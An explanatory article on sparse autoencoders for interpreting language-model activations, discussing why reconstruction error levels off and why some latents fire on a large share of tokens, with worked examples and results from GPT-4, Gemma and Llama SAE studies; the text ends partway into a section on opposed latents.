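# Sparse autoencoder reconstruction error and dense latents: training defects or dense structure in activations?

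## How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation, and what it leaves over

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few learned directions, picked from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how neural networks compute their outputs, train SAEs on language models because single neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The directions an SAE learns have one recognisable subject more often than neurons do.

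The sum leaves part of the internal state unexplained, however large the dictionary grows. Some of the learned directions are also active on a tenth or more of all tokens, although training favours rare use. Researchers disagree about what the unexplained part and these frequently active directions are, and the disagreement starts from the assumptions behind the method.

### Activations as sums of features

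A language model processes text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer computes something from that list and adds the result to it. The value of the residual stream at one token, after one layer, is an activation, which is a vector x with n entries, or equivalently a point in n-dimensional space. For open models such as Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, n is below 5,000.

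The usual working assumption about these vectors is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each property the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog", has its own fixed direction in the space, and that an activation is the sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its property is present:

x ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Here wⱼ is the direction of feature j and aⱼ is its strength on the current token. The features can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text, but the step from feature strengths to activation has to be linear. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give a reason to expect this: a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction.

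A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly represents far more than 5,000 properties. The superposition hypothesis is that the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. High-dimensional spaces have room for this because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. However, the overlap causes interference. When one feature is active, every feature with an overlapping direction appears slightly active too.

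Whether storing more features than dimensions is worth the interference between them depends on how often the features occur. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature was present. When features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

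*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), illustrates why rarity matters with three feature directions in a plane, at 120° to each other. If exactly one feature is active, the activation has a negative overlap with the other two directions, so discarding negative readings recovers the active feature perfectly. If all three are equally active, their contributions cancel to zero, and no method can distinguish that activation from one with no active features.

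If a model uses superposition, its features should mostly be rare, and one can try to recover them by searching for a set of directions such that every activation combines only a few of them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, treated this search as sparse dictionary learning, a problem that Olshausen and Field had studied in the 1990s. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) explicitly assumes that every possible activation is close to a nonnegative combination of at most k feature directions. It also acknowledges that some features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

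"At most k" is an assumption about activations that nobody derived from measuring them. The argument from superposition explains how a network can store many rare features, but it doesn't rule out the network also storing a few features that are present nearly all the time.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list f of m numbers, most of them zero. The decoder turns that list back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

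f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E is a matrix with one row per dictionary entry, b is a list of offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative. The columns d₁, …, dₘ of the matrix D are the learned directions, usually scaled to length one, and c is a constant vector. The SAE's width, m, is normally much larger than n. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports widths up to 16 million on GPT-4.

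Each dictionary entry, with its row of E and its column of D, is called a latent. "Feature" is better reserved for what the language model itself represents, because whether a given latent matches such a feature must be tested.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c over billions of activations to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, x − x̂. The second penalises codes that are not sparse, and the constant λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Neither term measures whether the latents are meaningful, though researchers hope that a good sparse reconstruction will produce meaningful ones.

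Finding the exact sparsest code for a vector is computationally intractable in general. Classical methods approximate it through repeated refinement, while an SAE's encoder uses only one matrix multiplication and one threshold. Bricken and colleagues chose this simple encoder partly for speed and partly because they worried that a stronger method could recover features that the language model, itself built from simple layers, cannot use. This choice makes the reconstruction error harder to interpret, because a simple encoder can produce the wrong code even when the dictionary contains the right directions.

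### Four ways of enforcing sparsity

SAE designs differ mainly in σ and S, and the differences matter later because they change which latents are cheap to use often.

**ReLU with an L1 penalty** is the original method. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and the penalty S is the sum of the entries of f. The penalty pushes small entries to zero, but it also grows with the size of the remaining entries, so the SAE systematically underestimates them, an effect called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates shrinkage with a single latent whose correct value is 1. With λ = 1, the loss (1 − f)² + f is smallest at f = ½.

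Gated SAEs, which the same paper introduced, split the encoder into a path that determines which latents are on and a path that estimates how strongly they activate. The L1 penalty applies only to the first path, so it no longer shrinks the magnitudes. In the paper's tests, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as the original method for comparable reconstruction.

**TopK** SAEs drop the penalty. They keep the k largest encoder outputs on each token and zero the rest, so the experimenter sets the number of active latents directly. Whether a latent fires depends on the other latents' values as well as its own. A variant, BatchTopK, keeps the largest outputs across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. Large SAEs tend to accumulate dead latents, which never fire. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of the dictionary was dead in their runs,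 and reduced this to 7% with better initial weights and an extra loss term that trains dead latents on the leftover error.

**JumpReLU** SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent, set values below it to zero, and pass values above it through unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that the encoder's value for an absent feature is low but not reliably negative, so a plain ReLU can activate the latent when the feature is absent. The training penalty counts active latents regardless of their size. This count has no useful gradient, so the method approximates one near the threshold.

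The L1 penalty grows with how strongly a latent fires, whereas TopK and JumpReLU restrict only how many latents fire.

### A worked example

Take activations with three entries and an SAE of width four, with these decoder directions:

d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), d₃ = (0, 0.8, −0.6), d₄ = (−0.6, 0, −0.8)

Let the encoder use the same four directions, set b and c to zero, and suppose that the average activation is zero as well. For the activation x = (3, 2, 1), the encoder multiplies x by each direction and gets 3, 2, 1 and −2.6. A TopK SAE with k = 2 keeps the first two numbers, so

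x̂ = 3d₁ + 2d₂ = (3, 1.2, 1.6)

and the reconstruction error is x − x̂ = (0, 0.8, −0.6). Its squared length is 1, the squared length of x is 14, and the SAE has left 1/14, or about 7%, unexplained.

The leftover vector is exactly d₃, a direction the dictionary already contains, and with k = 3 the error would vanish. An L1 penalty with λ = 2 would also leave two latents active here, but their optimal values would be 2 and 1 instead of 3 and 2. This shrinkage triples the squared error, to 3/14. In a real model nobody knows the true directions, so we can't identify the cause of an error this way. A missing latent, a tight budget and a shrunken magnitude can all contribute to the same error vector.

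### Measuring sparsity and error

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. A latent's firing frequency is the share of tokens on which it is active. The firing frequencies of all the latents add up to L0, so an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 50 has an average firing frequency of 0.3%. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, which is over thirty times the average in this SAE.

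The standard score for reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). In the form that Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, write out, it is

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation and both averages run over many tokens. An SAE that always returned the mean would score 1, and a perfect one 0. The 7% above is this ratio for a single token.

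A low FVU is informative only at a sparsity and width where the SAE has to find structure to achieve it. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches n. It is also trivial for an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token, which could store a direction for every activation, but we would learn nothing from its dictionary.

### Principal components and R²

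The evidence repeatedly uses principal components, an older statistical tool. The activations from many tokens form a cloud of points in n dimensions. The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which the cloud is most spread out. Each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones, up to a total of n. Each component accounts for a share of the total variance. Principal components can't list superposed features, because there are never more components than dimensions, but they show where most of the variance lies.

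This matters for FVU, which weights each direction by its variance. If the first entry of the activations in the example instead swings between −30 and 30 while the others stay small, PC1 is essentially the first axis. For the token (30, 2, 1), the same SAE makes the same error, (0, 0.8, −0.6), but the ratio of squared error to squared length drops from 1/14 to 1/905, about 0.1%, even though the SAE still misses a fifth of the squared length in the other two dimensions.

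Linear regression predicts one quantity from a weighted sum of others plus a constant, chosen to minimize the squared errors. R² is the share of the target's variance that the prediction captures. An R² of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means one no better than guessing the average. FVU is 1 − R² with the SAE's reconstruction as the prediction. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used linear regression to predict the reconstruction *error* from the activation, and scored the result on tokens held out of the fit. In the toy example, if the SAE dropped d₃ on every token and reconstructed the rest perfectly, the error would be a fixed linear function of x and R² would be 1. If it dropped d₃ on only some tokens, depending on the competition, a linear map would predict only part of the error.

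A linear regression can have a low R² even when the information is present. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored in one dimension with opposite signs, x = a₁ − a₂, where each feature is independently present, at strength 1, with probability p. Reading positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second fails only when both are present, and for p = 5% it reaches an R² of about 0.95 for each feature. The best linear prediction has an R² of 0.5, however rare the features are.

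### The open question

An SAE returns a sparse code for any activation. A TopK SAE with k = 50, for example, uses at most 50 latents even on pure noise. A low L0 is therefore no evidence that the activations have sparse structure. If they don't, the mismatch has to appear in the reconstruction error or in latents that fire far more often than they should, but poor training could produce either result. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or in the extreme case plain noise, that a sparse dictionary represents badly. Sun and colleagues asked whether dense latents are by-products of optimisation or track signals that are dense in the model itself.

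The leftover error and the constantly firing latents may come from poor training or from activations that are not sparse. Better objectives and optimisers can repair training defects. But if a component of the activation really is dense or curved, no sparse dictionary of single directions will capture it well, and it needs a different kind of description.

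## Error that levels off and latents that fire constantly

The disagreement grew out of two findings from 2024. As researchers widened their SAEs, the reconstruction error fell more and more slowly and appeared to be leveling off well above zero. They also found a few latents that fired on 20% to 40% of all tokens.

### The scaling law for reconstruction error

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained TopK SAEs of many widths on GPT-4 activations from five sixths of the way through the network. They report error as FVU, computed on activations rescaled to length one. They trained the SAEs in their main series until the error had practically stopped falling, so that short training would not distort the effect of width.

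Errors in machine learning often follow a power law, L(m) = A·m⁻ᵃ, where m is here the width of the SAE. Each doubling of the width then multiplies the error by the same factor, 2⁻ᵃ, and the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The SAE errors bent away from such a line, and a power law with an added constant fitted them substantially better:

L(m) = A·m⁻ᵃ + e

The constant e is the irreducible term, or floor. Gao and colleagues had not expected to need one, because an arbitrarily wide SAE can reproduce its input perfectly, whereas a language model has an irreducible loss because text is partly unpredictable.

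They then fitted width and sparsity together. With m for the width (the paper writes n), k for the number of active latents and natural logarithms, the law for GPT-4 is

L(m, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first exponential shrinks as the SAE gets wider. The second doesn't contain m at all, so it is the floor.

For k = 32, ln k is 3.47 and the floor is exp(−1.32 − 0.295) = 0.199. For 16 million latents (2²⁴, so ln m = 16.64), the first exponent is −0.50 + 0.90 − 0.28 − 2.42 = −2.30, which gives 0.100. The predicted error is therefore 0.299, and two thirds of it is floor. The same calculation for other widths, and for k = 128, gives:

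| Width | k = 32, falling part | k = 32, total (floor 0.199) | k = 128, falling part | k = 128, total (floor 0.177) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.220 | 0.419 | 0.159 | 0.336 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.157 | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.277 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.054 | 0.231 |

Collecting the terms that contain ln m gives the exponent a = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k, which is 0.163 at k = 32 and 0.221 at k = 128. At k = 32, doubling the width removes only 11% of the falling part, and halving that part requires an SAE about 71 times wider. Starting from 16 million latents, that would mean 1.2 billion latents, and the predicted error would still be 0.25. Gao and colleagues also found that the number of training tokens needed for convergence grows roughly as m to the power 0.65. If that trend continued, the larger SAE would need over a thousand times as much compute.

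### How much weight the constant can bear

The floor of 0.20 comes from extending a fitted curve past its data, rather than from observing a plateau, where SAEs with very different widths have the same error. Even at 16 million latents, a third of the predicted error comes from the part that is still falling. That prediction is also an extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train their 16-million-latent SAE to convergence and left it out of the converged series. They also report the six constants without error bars.

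The constant can't be the literal limit either. Gao and colleagues point out that, with their choice of initial weights, an infinitely wide TopK SAE would be optimal before any training, so the law must fail at some width. The constant only describes the trend over the widths used in the fit. It also depends on the training method. Training to convergence shows the best reconstruction that method reaches, and a better encoder or optimiser might reach a lower error.

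One possible cause of the bend in the curve is noise, meaning a part of the activation with no structure for a dictionary to learn. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with k = 32 on random Gaussian vectors with 768 entries, the same size as GPT-2 small's activations. As width increased, the error fell with an exponent of 0.04 on the random vectors, against about 0.26 on the real activations. At these rates, halving the error takes a 14-fold increase in width on the real activations and a 2²⁵-fold increase, or about 34 million, on the random vectors.

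Widening the dictionary barely helps reconstruct random vectors because they have no favoured directions. It only raises the chance that some entry will happen to align more closely with a given vector. In 768 dimensions, the best match among 16 million random directions captures about 4% of a random vector's squared length, and doubling the number of directions adds less than 0.2 percentage points.

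Suppose that activations are a mixture of structure and noise. Between 131,072 and 16 million latents, an error component with an exponent of 0.26 shrinks by 72%, while one with an exponent of 0.04 shrinks by 18%. The total error falls steeply at first, then flattens as the slow component comes to make up most of it. Over any range of widths that is practical to train, the slow component is hard to tell from a constant.

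This experiment shows that noise would bend the law, but not that GPT-4's activations contain noise, because anything that a sparse dictionary approximates very slowly would have the same effect. Gao and colleagues suggest a spectrum of components with different amounts of structure, each with its own exponent, and say that they don't fully understand the term.

The floor also depends on k, which is evidence against treating it as a fixed amount of noise in the model. In the fit, each doubling of k lowers the floor by about 6%, plausibly because each additional active latent captures a little more of any vector, structured or not. Raising k can therefore reduce error that extra width barely reduces. The fitted formula describes this only for small k. At k = 100,000, where reconstruction would be trivial, it still gives a floor of 0.10.

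### Newer SAE suites

In the closest thing to a replication on an open model, *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (November 2026), Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov trained BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 32 active latents on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At their largest training budget, 1.28 billion tokens, the best SAEs with 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 latents left 34.7%, 31.9%, 29.7% and 28.0% of the variance unexplained. Successive doublings cut the error by 8%, 7% and 6%. A pure power law would cut it by the same percentage each time, so the measured errors bend away from a power law.

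But part of that bend comes from undertraining. When Koriagin and colleagues trained on 1.28 billion tokens instead of 640 million, the narrowest SAE improved by less than 0.1 percentage points and the widest by almost 0.9. The widest SAE had evidently not finished improving at 640 million tokens, which flattens the right-hand end of the curve.

Their fitted law has a separate term for insufficient data and puts the floor at 0.24. This is close to the 0.20 for GPT-4, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because their width exponent is 0.49, three times the GPT-4 value at the same sparsity. The exponent and the floor can trade off in the fit, since a steeper decline levels off sooner and leaves more of the error to the constant term. An eightfold range of widths is too narrow to estimate either precisely. The main results are also single runs without confidence intervals.

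The same experiments show that this floor depends strongly on sparsity. A JumpReLU SAE with 32,000 latents, about 100 of them active per token, explained 76.3% of the variance. The fitted law predicts that an SAE with 32 active latents would explain at most 76.0%, however wide it is.

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted the law of Gao and colleagues to a much larger set of SAEs, all 844 residual-stream SAEs in Gemma Scope, an open collection of JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Five sixths of the way through the network, they obtained a width exponent within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 figure at k = 50. The floor was harder to estimate because most layers have SAEs of only two widths, and two points can't distinguish a curve that levels off from one that keeps falling. Only six of the 68 layers had enough widths to estimate a floor, and the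 SAEs of different widths had different training budgets. Zaher and colleagues conclude that added width reduces the leftover error only slowly over the trainable range, and they leave open whether that error would persist at infinite width.

Reconstruction error varies a lot between layers and models. On the task prompts used in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 latents left 6% of the variance unexplained after the first layer of Gemma 2 2B and 53% at layer 22. Small models' activations seem to be easier to reconstruct. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) lists an SAE with 131,072 latents on a four-layer model that left 16% unexplained at an L0 of 33, whereas the law for GPT-4 predicts 42% at the same width and nearly the same sparsity. This comparison is loose because training and normalisation differed, but Gao and colleagues found the same tendency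 within the GPT-4 family. At fixed k, larger models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly with width.

Widening an SAE doesn't reliably help. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the chat-tuned version of Qwen3 1.7B. On the outputs of attention layers, the wider SAEs preserved the model's performance less consistently, and at one early layer the wider SAE reconstructed the activations unusually badly. A wide dictionary can always contain a copy of a narrow one and leave the remaining entries unused, so when a wider SAE does worse at the same sparsity, the cause must be training rather than the activations.

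Together, these results are strong evidence that the decline in reconstruction error slows. They are much weaker evidence that the error has a nonzero floor, and even weaker evidence for any particular value of that floor.

### How many latents are dense

Reports of dense latents began in the same year. Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly compared SAE designs in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates June 2024*, a collection of notes whose results are meant to be treated like remarks at a lab meeting. According to Rajamanoharan and colleagues' summary, TopK SAEs had more high-frequency latents than Gated SAEs, and these latents were harder to interpret when many latents were active per token.

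Rajamanoharan and colleagues then counted dense latents at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. They ran SAEs with 131,000 latents over 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens and recorded how often each latent fired. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and JumpReLU SAEs had about as many as TopK SAEs or fewer. Even in the SAEs with the highest L0, fewer than 80 latents were dense, or less than 0.06% of the dictionary.

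These few latents make up a much larger share of the active latents than of the dictionary. If 78 latents each fire on at least 10% of tokens, an average of at least 7.8 of them fire per token. In an SAE with an L0 of 100, that is about 8% of the active latents.

At the looser threshold of 1% of tokens, the Gated SAEs had about as many frequent latents as the JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more where reconstruction was best. In histograms for SAEs with an L0 of about 70, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have a small separate hump of very frequent latents, while Gated SAEs have a broad shoulder between 1% and 10% and no hump. This fits the difference in how they are trained. The L1 penalty in Gated SAEs grows with activation strength, so it is large for a strong latent that is nearly always on, while the other two designs don't penalize a latent more for activating strongly.

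The separate hump in the Gemma SAEs also suggests that dense latents are a distinct group, though it is so small that Rajamanoharan and colleagues needed a logarithmic axis to make it visible. Gao and colleagues found no such separation in their TopK SAEs, where the logarithms of the firing frequencies followed a roughly bell-shaped curve with a single peak. Dense latents could just be the upper tail of that curve.

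### How interpretable they are

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that high-frequency JumpReLU latents tended to be less interpretable than others, and that they became more interpretable in sparser SAEs. In the same paper, five human raters judged 405 latents, and the language model Gemini Flash wrote explanations for 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and tried to predict the latents' activity from them. The raters scored the three SAE designs about equally, and the automatic scores differed only slightly. These overall scores provide almost no information about dense latents, because when fewer than 0.06% of latents are dense, a random sample of 1,000 contains fewer than one on average.

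Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues later criticised this standard method because an average over uniformly sampled latents doesn't penalise an SAE for having frequent latents that nobody can interpret. They explored weighting each latent's score by how often it fires, which would give the 78 latents in the example above about 8% of the total weight instead of 0.06%.

Automatic scores can also err in the other direction. One measure that Gao and colleagues used describes a latent by the token patterns on which it fires, and checks only whether the latent is on or off. Very dense latents score well because a description that covers nearly every token is nearly always right.

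### The recurring dense latents of GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues also examined the densest latents by hand in SAEs they had trained in different ways and at different widths on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The same latents recurred across these SAEs.

The two densest latents track position in the text. One fires more strongly on later tokens and is active on about 40% of tokens. The other fires more strongly on earlier tokens, except the first, and is active on about 35%. Both appeared likely to fire more often if the TopK rule didn't cut off their lower values, so these rates probably understate how dense the underlying signal is.

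The third is a latent for the first token, active on about 30% of tokens. Its value at the first token is nearly always between 14.6 and 14.8. Its values elsewhere are much smaller. Gao and colleagues could not interpret these smaller values and suspect they are interference from other directions. The texts in these experiments were 64 tokens long, so first tokens make up only 1.6% of all tokens, and around 95% of this latent's activations occur elsewhere.

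Another latent, active on about 20% of tokens, responds to repetition. It fires most strongly on series of dates, chapter numbers, repeated phrases and chess notation, but most of its randomly sampled activations look unrelated to these. For both the repetition latent and the first-token latent, there seems to be another latent pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues interpret these opposing pairs as a symptom of failed optimisation.

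These cases don't all have the same explanation. Every token has a position, so a latent that measures position should fire often. Few tokens are first, and the latent for that property is dense only because of its many weak firings. A high firing frequency therefore doesn't show by itself that the model represents something dense. The recurrence still needs explaining, because random accidents of training would not produce the same few latents in one SAE after another.

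### The sparsity budget links the two findings

Allowing more active latents lowers the reconstruction error and raises the number of dense latents. In the Gemma SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw the share of dense latents drop close to zero at the sparsest settings, where reconstruction was worst. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. From about k = 256, and clearly at k = 512, some of these SAEs had many dense latents, which were noticeably less interpretable. At k = 512, the scaling trends also bent, and the error depended much less on width.

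They had looked for this because an SAE can always learn the k directions with the most variance and use them on every token, much as PCA does, instead of learning a sparse code. This strategy works poorly when k is small, but it becomes competitive as k approaches the number of dimensions.

The same trade-off applies to any single component that is present on nearly every token. The SAE can use one of its k active latents for that component almost all the time, which makes that latent dense, or it can leave the component in the reconstruction error and use the k latents for other features.

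## The first view: both are defects of training

The most conservative explanation keeps the assumption that activations are sparse sums of features and attributes both problems to the SAEs. On this view, a better objective, encoder or choice of L0 would remove the dense latents and most of the leftover error.

Nobody has defended this view in full. Several groups have supported parts of it, though most of them doubt some other part. Gao and colleagues thought that better optimisers and learning-rate schedules could probably improve their SAEs greatly, and that better techniques and greater scale might fix the many latents that still lacked a single clear meaning. But they also suggested that activations may contain noise or other kinds of structure. Google DeepMind researchers found a way to train away dense latents but were unsure whether dense latents should be removed.

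SAEs can do badly even on data with known features, which is one reason to take this view seriously. In a synthetic experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features, and those were the most frequent ones. The unexplained 29% is close to the 28% that the widest SAE of Koriagin and colleagues left unexplained on Llama 3.1 8B. The match itself means little, since the synthetic figure depends on the design of the data, but the experiment shows that an error of this size needn't come from anything unusual in the activations.

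### Why an L0 penalty permits dense latents

JumpReLU training adds λ to the loss for each active latent, so the average penalty is λ times the average L0, which is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies. In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (2025), Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith of Google DeepMind point out that this penalty depends only on the average of those frequencies, not their spread. A dictionary in which every latent fires rarely can have the same penalty as one in which a few latents fire constantly and the rest fire even less often. Much the same is true of TopK SAEs, where k fixes the sum of the firing frequencies.

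If a latent's direction has length one and is perpendicular to the other active directions, firing with strength a removes a² from the squared error and adds λ to the penalty. Firing therefore lowers the loss whenever a is greater than √λ, regardless of how often the latent fires on other tokens. If some component of the activation is stronger than √λ on half of all tokens, the best latent for it is dense, because it fires on all of those tokens.

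This argument is limited, because the same calculation shows only that the penalty permits dense latents. A latent becomes dense only if firing that often reduces the reconstruction error. That requires something for it to reconstruct, which must come from the activations or from the other latents' failure to represent them.

### Charging more for frequent latents

The snippet by Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith belongs to a longer research update by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, and proposes a penalty that rises faster than the firing frequency. With ωᵢ for the frequency of latent i, estimated on each training batch, the quadratic-frequency penalty is

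λ × Σ ωᵢ(1 + ωᵢ/ω₀)

The first term in the brackets gives the ordinary L0 penalty. The second adds a penalty on the squared frequencies, and the constant ω₀ sets the frequency at which the two penalties are equal.

Compare a dictionary of 1,000 latents that each fire on 1% of tokens with one in which 10 latents fire on 50% and the other 990 on about 0.5%. Leaving out the common factor λ, the penalties are:

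| | 1,000 latents at 1% | 10 at 50%, 990 at about 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary L0 penalty | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of squared frequencies | 0.1 | 2.53 |
| Quadratic-frequency penalty, ω₀ = 0.1 | 11 | 35.3 |
| Quadratic-frequency penalty, ω₀ = 0.01 | 20 | 262.5 |

The two dictionaries are equally sparse under the ordinary penalty, but the new penalty is over three times as large for the second as for the first at ω₀ = 0.1, and thirteen times as large at ω₀ = 0.01. Nearly all of the difference comes from the ten dense latents.

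One more firing now adds λ(1 + 2ω/ω₀) to the loss instead of λ. With ω₀ = 0.1, that is 1.2λ for a latent that fires 1% of the time and 11λ for one that fires 50% of the time. Each extra firing of the dense latent therefore has to remove about nine times as much squared error to lower the total loss. Training raises the dense latent's threshold, so it fires less often, and the penalty for an extra firing falls until it equals the reduction in squared error from that firing.

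A simpler penalty would penalize only the squared frequencies. Smith and colleagues advise against it because it penalizes very rare latents too little and so tends to bunch all the frequencies around the average. Keeping the ordinary term leaves the lower part of the distribution roughly unchanged.

### What happened on Gemma 2

Smith and colleagues tested the penalty on SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained from scratch on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They tried ω₀ = 0.1 and 0.01 and compared the results with ordinary JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs.

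The high-frequency latents largely disappeared, and the rest of the frequency histogram kept its shape, most clearly at ω₀ = 0.1. At a given L0, the new SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than ordinary JumpReLU SAEs. This is unsurprising because their training no longer optimises for L0 directly. They still compared favourably with the TopK and Gated SAEs.

Of these results, the small loss in reconstruction best supports the first view. If dense latents carried information that only dense latents can carry, suppressing them at a fixed L0 should have made reconstruction much worse.

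The effect on interpretability depends on how one averages the automatic scores. These again measured how well a language model could predict a latent's activity from a written explanation. When every latent was weighted equally, the scores showed no clear pattern, though the JumpReLU variants did slightly worse than Gated and TopK SAEs.

Smith and colleagues put more weight on their frequency-weighted average, and justify this with an extreme case in which an SAE for N-dimensional activations uses N latents to reconstruct everything, while all the others respond to particular pairs of adjacent tokens. If the dictionary is much larger than N, this SAE gets an excellent equal-weight score, even though the N latents that reconstruct the activations are opaque.

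On the frequency-weighted average, nearly all the SAEs became less interpretable as L0 rose. The SAEs with the new penalty instead became more interpretable at high L0, and they tended to score higher than ordinary JumpReLU SAEs. Smith and colleagues had no good explanation for this reversal. Gated SAEs seemed to score best at low L0, so the evidence supports controlling frequent latents in some way more than it supports this particular penalty.

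### Removed or merely divided

The authors have doubts that weaken the result considerably. They worry, for example, that the penalty may split a dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret, which they call "sweeping the problem under the rug".

The arithmetic makes this a serious possibility. At ω₀ = 0.1, a latent that fires on 50% of tokens contributes 0.5 × (1 + 5) = 3 to the penalty. If six latents with the same decoder direction replace it, each firing on a different sixth of those tokens, the reconstruction and the L0 stay the same, but the total contribution falls to about 0.92. Each new latent fires on only 8.3% of tokens, so the histogram shows no dense latents, although the component they reconstruct is as dense as before. The five extra latents take up a negligible share of a dictionary of 131,000.

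The encoder has to assign each token to one of the six new latents, and it could do this by the topic of the text. Each new latent would then fire only within its topic. An automatic explanation that named the topic might score better than any explanation of the original latent, even though it would not describe the shared component.

Splitting would produce groups of latents with nearly identical directions in the dictionary. Smith and colleagues don't report looking for such groups. They note that Gated SAEs could be splitting dense latents too, which would fit the broad shoulder between 1% and 10% in the Gated histograms for Gemma 2 9B.

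A reader commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that the frequent latents could be axes of a dense subspace, or of a common feature with several dimensions. Such latents would fire often and be hard to interpret individually. If so, breaking them up would improve the interpretability scores but move the dictionary further from the model's features. The reader also thought the penalty on the spread of frequencies was ad hoc, because it has no motivation comparable to that of the usual sparsity loss, which at least relates to the description length of the activations.

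The authors conceded in reply that something like this was "pretty plausible" and presented the penalty as a proof of concept. They argued that ad hoc training methods are acceptable as long as the evaluation measures what one cares about. The reader answered that automatic interpretability scores don't do that reliably. I find this objection hard to answer, because the case for the penalty rests mostly on those scores.

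### The choice made for Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind nevertheless used a version of the idea in its next public release. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Their main sparsity penalty is

λ × (2/L0\*) × (‖f(x)‖₀ − L0\*)²

where ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of active latents and L0\* is the number the experimenter wants. Despite the square, this is not the quadratic-frequency penalty. It depends only on how many latents are active, so it permits dense latents just as the ordinary L0 penalty does. McDougall and colleagues therefore added a second penalty aimed specifically at high-frequency latents.

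With an aggressive version of this second penalty, they eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens, measured on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Among the remaining latents in the Gemma 3 1B SAEs, those that fired more often were still slightly less interpretable. The release shows that training can cap firing frequency. But McDougall and colleagues don't compare these SAEs with ones trained without the penalty, so we can't tell whether the cap makes the SAEs worse in other ways or whether the dense latents split.

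They also trained with a Matryoshka loss, which has the opposite effect. It requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation reasonably well on its own, so the early latents fire much more often than the later ones. How often a latent fires therefore depends partly on the objective, whatever the activations are like. The paper also lists the search for "truly non-linear features" among its open problems, which leaves open the possibility that better training won't account for everything.

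### Opposed latents

Gao and colleagues blamed failed optimisation for the opposed pairs of latents in GPT-2 small. These pairs suggest a different defect, in which one latent may cancel the other's spurious activations.

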